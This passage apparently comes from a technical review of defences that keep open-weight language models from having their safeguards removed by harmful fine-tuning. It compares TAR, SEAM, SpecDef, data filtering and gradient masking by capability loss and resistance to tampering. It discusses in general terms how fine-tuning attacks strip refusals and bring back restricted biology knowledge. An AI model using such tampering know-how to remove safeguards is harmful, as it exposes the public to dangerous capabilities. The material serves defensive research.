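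Poor settings caused some of the lost capability. The researchers tuned Booster and a variant of TAR to minimise harmfulness after a weaker attack. Although they didn't select for capability, the capability drop shrank in five of six cases. It fell from 14 points to 8 for Booster on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 13 to 7 for the TAR variant on the Llama base model. The original settings were therefore not on the Pareto front between capability and resistance to that weaker attack. Neither set of settings helped much against the full-strength attack, after which harmfulness was always at least 0.82.

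These capability scores come from 560 questions, so each has a standard error of about 2 points. That is small compared with the largest losses, but it makes the differences between the milder defences uncertain.

The benchmark includes harmless fine-tuning as a possible cause of lost safeguards. It measures how harmful the model becomes and its general knowledge, but not how well it learned the harmless task, so it doesn't show whether a defended model can still be trained for benign uses. A defence that made all fine-tuning nearly impossible would score very well.

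### Setting harmful and useful gradients against each other

TAR leaves the angle between harmful and useful gradients to chance. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train a model to make the two gradients point in opposite directions. Their method, SEAM, adds the cosine between them to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{\langle g_{\text{harm}},\, g_{\text{task}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{harm}}\|\,\|g_{\text{task}}\|}$$

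The gradient $g_{\text{harm}}$ comes from harmful requests with compliant answers, and $g_{\text{task}}$ comes from Alpaca's everyday instructions. Lowering this loss moves the cosine between the two gradients towards −1.

In the two-weight example for comparison C, the task gradient was (0, 2) and the harmful gradient was (−1, 2), so a harmful step with a learning rate of 0.01 also lowered the task loss by 0.04. If SEAM moves the model to a position where the harmful gradient is (−1, −2) and the task gradient is still (0, 2), a harmful step at the same learning rate raises the task loss by 0.04. Wang and colleagues call the model self-destructive because an attacker who trains it to comply with harmful requests also makes it worse at other tasks.

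A useful step likewise raises the harmful loss. If the opposition holds, ordinary fine-tuning should therefore leave the safeguards intact or even strengthen them.

SEAM's complete loss has two more parts. An unlearning loss raises the model's loss on harmful data, so an attacker has to fine-tune further and damages the model more in the process. A third loss rewards refusing the harmful requests in that data, which keeps the model stable. Without this third loss, the model's general performance was close to guessing.

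Minimising a cosine between gradients is harder than minimising an ordinary loss, because the training program needs to know how the gradients themselves change as the weights move. This information is in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which for 7 billion weights has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. SEAM avoids computing it by nudging the weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $\delta$ and measuring the gradient again:

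$$H\delta \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon\delta) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

If the nudge is too large, curvature makes the estimate inaccurate, and if it is too small, rounding errors do. A nudge of 0.001 worked well. Including the cosine loss roughly tripled the training time, although the procedure took only 500 steps.

The table compares the original Llama 2 7B chat model with the SEAM version. The first four rows are scores at release, and the last four are scores after fine-tuning each model on a harmless task.

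| Test | Original | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 30.1 | 30.7 |
| ARC-easy (science questions) | 73.2 | 71.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| SST2 after fine-tuning (film reviews) | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| AG News after fine-tuning (news topics) | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| GSM8K after fine-tuning (mathematics) | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| AlpacaEval after fine-tuning (instructions) | 40.4 | 43.7 |

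SEAM lowered the average score at release by 0.8 points. After harmless fine-tuning, no score was more than 1.5 points below the original model's, and the gap in mathematics is small enough to be due to chance. Unlike TAR's economics test, this evaluation includes a comparison with an unprotected model. The comparison covers final scores but not the number of steps needed to reach them, and two of the four tasks are easy.

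After harmful fine-tuning, with 20 runs at each of five intensities, the original model kept its general abilities and had an average harmfulness score between 47 and 80. The SEAM model's average harmfulness score never exceeded 5.5, but its average general score fell from about 48 to about 26 as the fine-tuning intensified, leaving it close to guessing on some of the tests.

A harmless user with slightly contaminated data seems to be safe from this collapse. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the SEAM model kept a general score of 50.8 and had a harmfulness score of 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the original. This may be because the harmless data outweighs the harmful data in the combined gradient. If the harmless and harmful gradients have equal lengths and are exactly opposed, a batch with 80% harmless data gives a combined gradient of $0.8g - 0.2g = 0.6g$, so the model still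 learns the useful task at 60% of the speed it would reach with clean data.

Wang and colleagues also tried a harder case, fine-tuning both models on 2,000 harmless requests that look dangerous. Afterwards, the SEAM model refused 8% of safe prompts and 98% of unsafe ones, compared with 14% and 90% for the original model. SEAM's protection therefore didn't stop the model from learning to be more helpful near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests.

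How far the gradients came to oppose each other is less certain. The paper shows the opposition with a principal component analysis of the gradients for one weight matrix, which reduces each gradient to a few coordinates. The plot leaves out the first component, on which harmful and harmless gradients already differed in the original model. The method also normally centres the data, which can make two groups look opposed whatever their original angle, as it did in Giordani's grids. An ablation is better evidence. When the researchers dropped the cosine loss and kept the other two parts, harmful fine-tuning no longer damaged the model's general abilities.

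If that result holds up, the angle between harmful and useful gradients depends on the model's weights, not only on the two tasks, and a developer can move to weights where the angle is favourable with little loss of capability. But this protection has had less outside testing than TAR's. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks adapted to the defence, and they call for more work on attackers who try to preserve the model's abilities. SDD, another defence meant to degrade a model during harmful fine-tuning, did poorly in *TamperBench*, which is a reason for caution.

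### Making all fine-tuning slower

Rosati and colleagues analyse resistance in terms of how much a defence slows harmful training. A perfect defence would make such training impossible, but a practical one might only need to make it take too many steps. The number of steps depends on curvature, because gradient descent must take shorter steps to remain stable when the curvature is high in any direction.

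Take a loss with two weights, $\tfrac{1}{2}(h u^2 + 0.01 v^2)$. The curvature is $h$ along $u$ and 0.01 along $v$. One step of gradient descent changes the weights to

$$u \leftarrow (1 - \eta h)\,u, \qquad v \leftarrow (1 - 0.01\,\eta)\,v$$

If $\eta$ is above $2/h$, each step takes $u$ past zero to a point farther away than where it started. The learning rate must therefore stay below $2/h$, and $v$ has to use the same rate. With $\eta = 1/h$, halving $v$ takes 69 steps when $h = 1$ and about 690,000 when $h = 10,000$. If $h$ keeps rising, the updates eventually become too small to change $v$ after rounding.

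A defender who wants to slow training can therefore raise the curvature. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of a network's loss has a lower bound that grows with the largest singular value of a weight matrix, other things being equal. They also argue that flattening the loss is unlikely to work because it allows longer steps. This may partly explain why Booster, which flattens the harmful loss, did poorly in *TamperBench*.

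Their own method, SpecDef, raises the singular values without changing what the model does. For a single weight, the idea is to replace 2 with the product of 20,000 and 0.0001. The output is the same, but adding just 0.0001 to the second factor now doubles it. For a weight matrix with the singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$, and inserts an extra layer that undoes the change:

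$$\underbrace{U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}}_{\text{extra layer}}\;\underbrace{U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top}}_{\text{new weights}} = U\Sigma V^{\top} = W$$

In the main experiments, the researchers changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Even with $\alpha$ set to a billion, scores on MMLU and three other ability tests moved by at most one point. The procedure needs no training and took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights. But it makes the model larger, and applying it to every layer of a small model more than doubled the number of weights.

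With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, attempts to retrain the model on restricted biology failed within about 20 steps at every learning rate tested. The model's predictions broke down instead of improving. SpecDef appears to have little downside by the two usual measures, since it leaves capability at release and training compute essentially unchanged.

The method makes benign fine-tuning harder too. The high curvature comes from the weights and slows learning on any data, so a hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own records would meet the same obstacle as an attacker. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the method "prevents training on all distributions". They recommend it for settings without a determined attacker, for example to stop people from removing safeguards by accident. But it does this by blocking the useful fine-tuning that causes such accidents. That is acceptable if a developer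 wants others to run the model but not adapt it, though adaptation is one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

This drawback doesn't depend on Comparison C, because SpecDef would block a useful task just as strongly even if that task's gradient were exactly opposed to the harmful one. Rosati and colleagues suggest that a later method might slow only some training by tying particular singular values to particular kinds of data. They also prove that a broad class of methods based on slowing convergence, including SpecDef, can't guarantee security against a knowledgeable attacker with enough resources.

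### Keeping dangerous knowledge out from the start

A developer can also act during pretraining, before the model has learned anything dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version they then used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep in the later stage of training. The stricter version used the keywords alone and removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage and 9.4% from the later one.

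The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology. They still lacked the filtered knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of restricted text, more than ten times the amount that models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Running the filtering classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training, but that figure assumes the developer was going to pretrain a model anyway. Applying the method to an existing model requires a complete new pretraining run.

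Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the restricted knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid a safeguard added after pretraining. This shows that filtering's protection lasts, but it doesn't show whether filtered models learn harmless tasks at full speed. There is little reason to expect them to learn more slowly, though, because filtering only removes some subjects from otherwise ordinary training text and adds no obstacle to later training.

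Rosati and colleagues found less resistance when they retested a filtered model. It resisted fine-tuning for 510 steps at one learning rate, but at a higher rate it scored above 60% on the biology questions after about 126 steps. The two teams may have measured different things, because O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models can answer without knowing any biology. They did this after finding that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test.

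Filtering also has a narrower purpose than refusal training, since it can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone includes in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that earlier models trained on data without toxic or harmful text weren't consistently harder to tamper with. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply. The low overhead of filtering therefore doesn't carry over to making refusals tamper-resistant.

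Mistakes by the filter cause another cost. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built catches 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are really hazardous. The rest is useful text that the model never sees. Shilov and colleagues keep the flagged text in the training data and control which weights it can change. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some attention heads and neurons for the unwanted subject and treats each example according to its label:

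- For text on the unwanted subject, the training program sets the gradient to zero for all the other weights, so only the reserved ones change.
- For text that is clearly harmless, it switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them.
- For text without a clear label, it trains all the weights normally.

Ponkshe et al. looked for a separate safety subspace in finished models and didn't find one. Gradient masking instead reserves a separate set of weights for a subject from the start of training. Labelled harmful and harmless examples update different weights, so the inner product of their updates is exactly zero. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of what the model learned about the subject.

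Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. The model needed about 6% more compute to learn general knowledge equally well. At any given level of general knowledge, the method removed more biology than filtering did, whether the filter excluded only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as with the stricter filter and seven times as many as with RMU.

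In a second test, the researchers removed Spanish from a small bilingual model. Masking damaged the model's English slightly more than filtering did, but it worked much better when the labels missed some of the Spanish text. Unlabelled Spanish examples still mostly changed the reserved weights. Less knowledge leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

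### Which costs come from inseparable gradients?

| Method | Capability at release | Harmless fine-tuning afterwards | Cost of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 7.5 to 12.6 points lower on MMLU | Works, but no undefended model for comparison | 48,000 simulated attack steps |
| SEAM | 0.8 points lower on average | About as good as the original on four tasks | 500 steps, each several times as slow |
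| SpecDef | Within 1 point | Blocked | Seconds |
| Data filtering | No loss found outside biology | Not measured | Under 1% of pretraining, plus a new pretraining run if the model exists |
| Gradient masking | Depends on compute | Not measured | About 6% more pretraining |

The method clearly determines how much compute is needed, which ranges from seconds to a full pretraining run. The angle between two gradients could not explain that range.

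Much of the capability lost at release also comes from the methods. If inseparable gradients made some capability loss unavoidable, every effective defence would lose at least that much, so the smallest loss among them is an upper limit on the unavoidable loss. SEAM puts that limit at under one point on general tests, if its resistance survives independent attacks. TAR's larger loss depended heavily on the weight of one loss term, and several defences in *TamperBench* reduced capability far more while hardly resisting tampering.

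There is less evidence on how well protected models can still learn harmless tasks. SpecDef severely reduces this ability, but it does so by slowing all training alike. SEAM's results suggest that harmful and useful gradients can be separated for everyday tasks. None of these studies measures the raw cosine similarity between harmful and useful gradients and then tests whether it predicts how much more slowly a protected model learns.

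Inseparable gradients are most likely to matter for useful tasks close to the restricted subject. Suppose a text explains a fact about viruses that both a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme could use. The harmful and useful gradients on that text are identical, with a cosine of 1, so no defence that acts only through the weights can block one and allow the other. Published tests mostly avoid this area. TAR's general score excludes the related subjects, and SEAM's useful tasks include film reviews and school mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately, but left out virology because it overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove.
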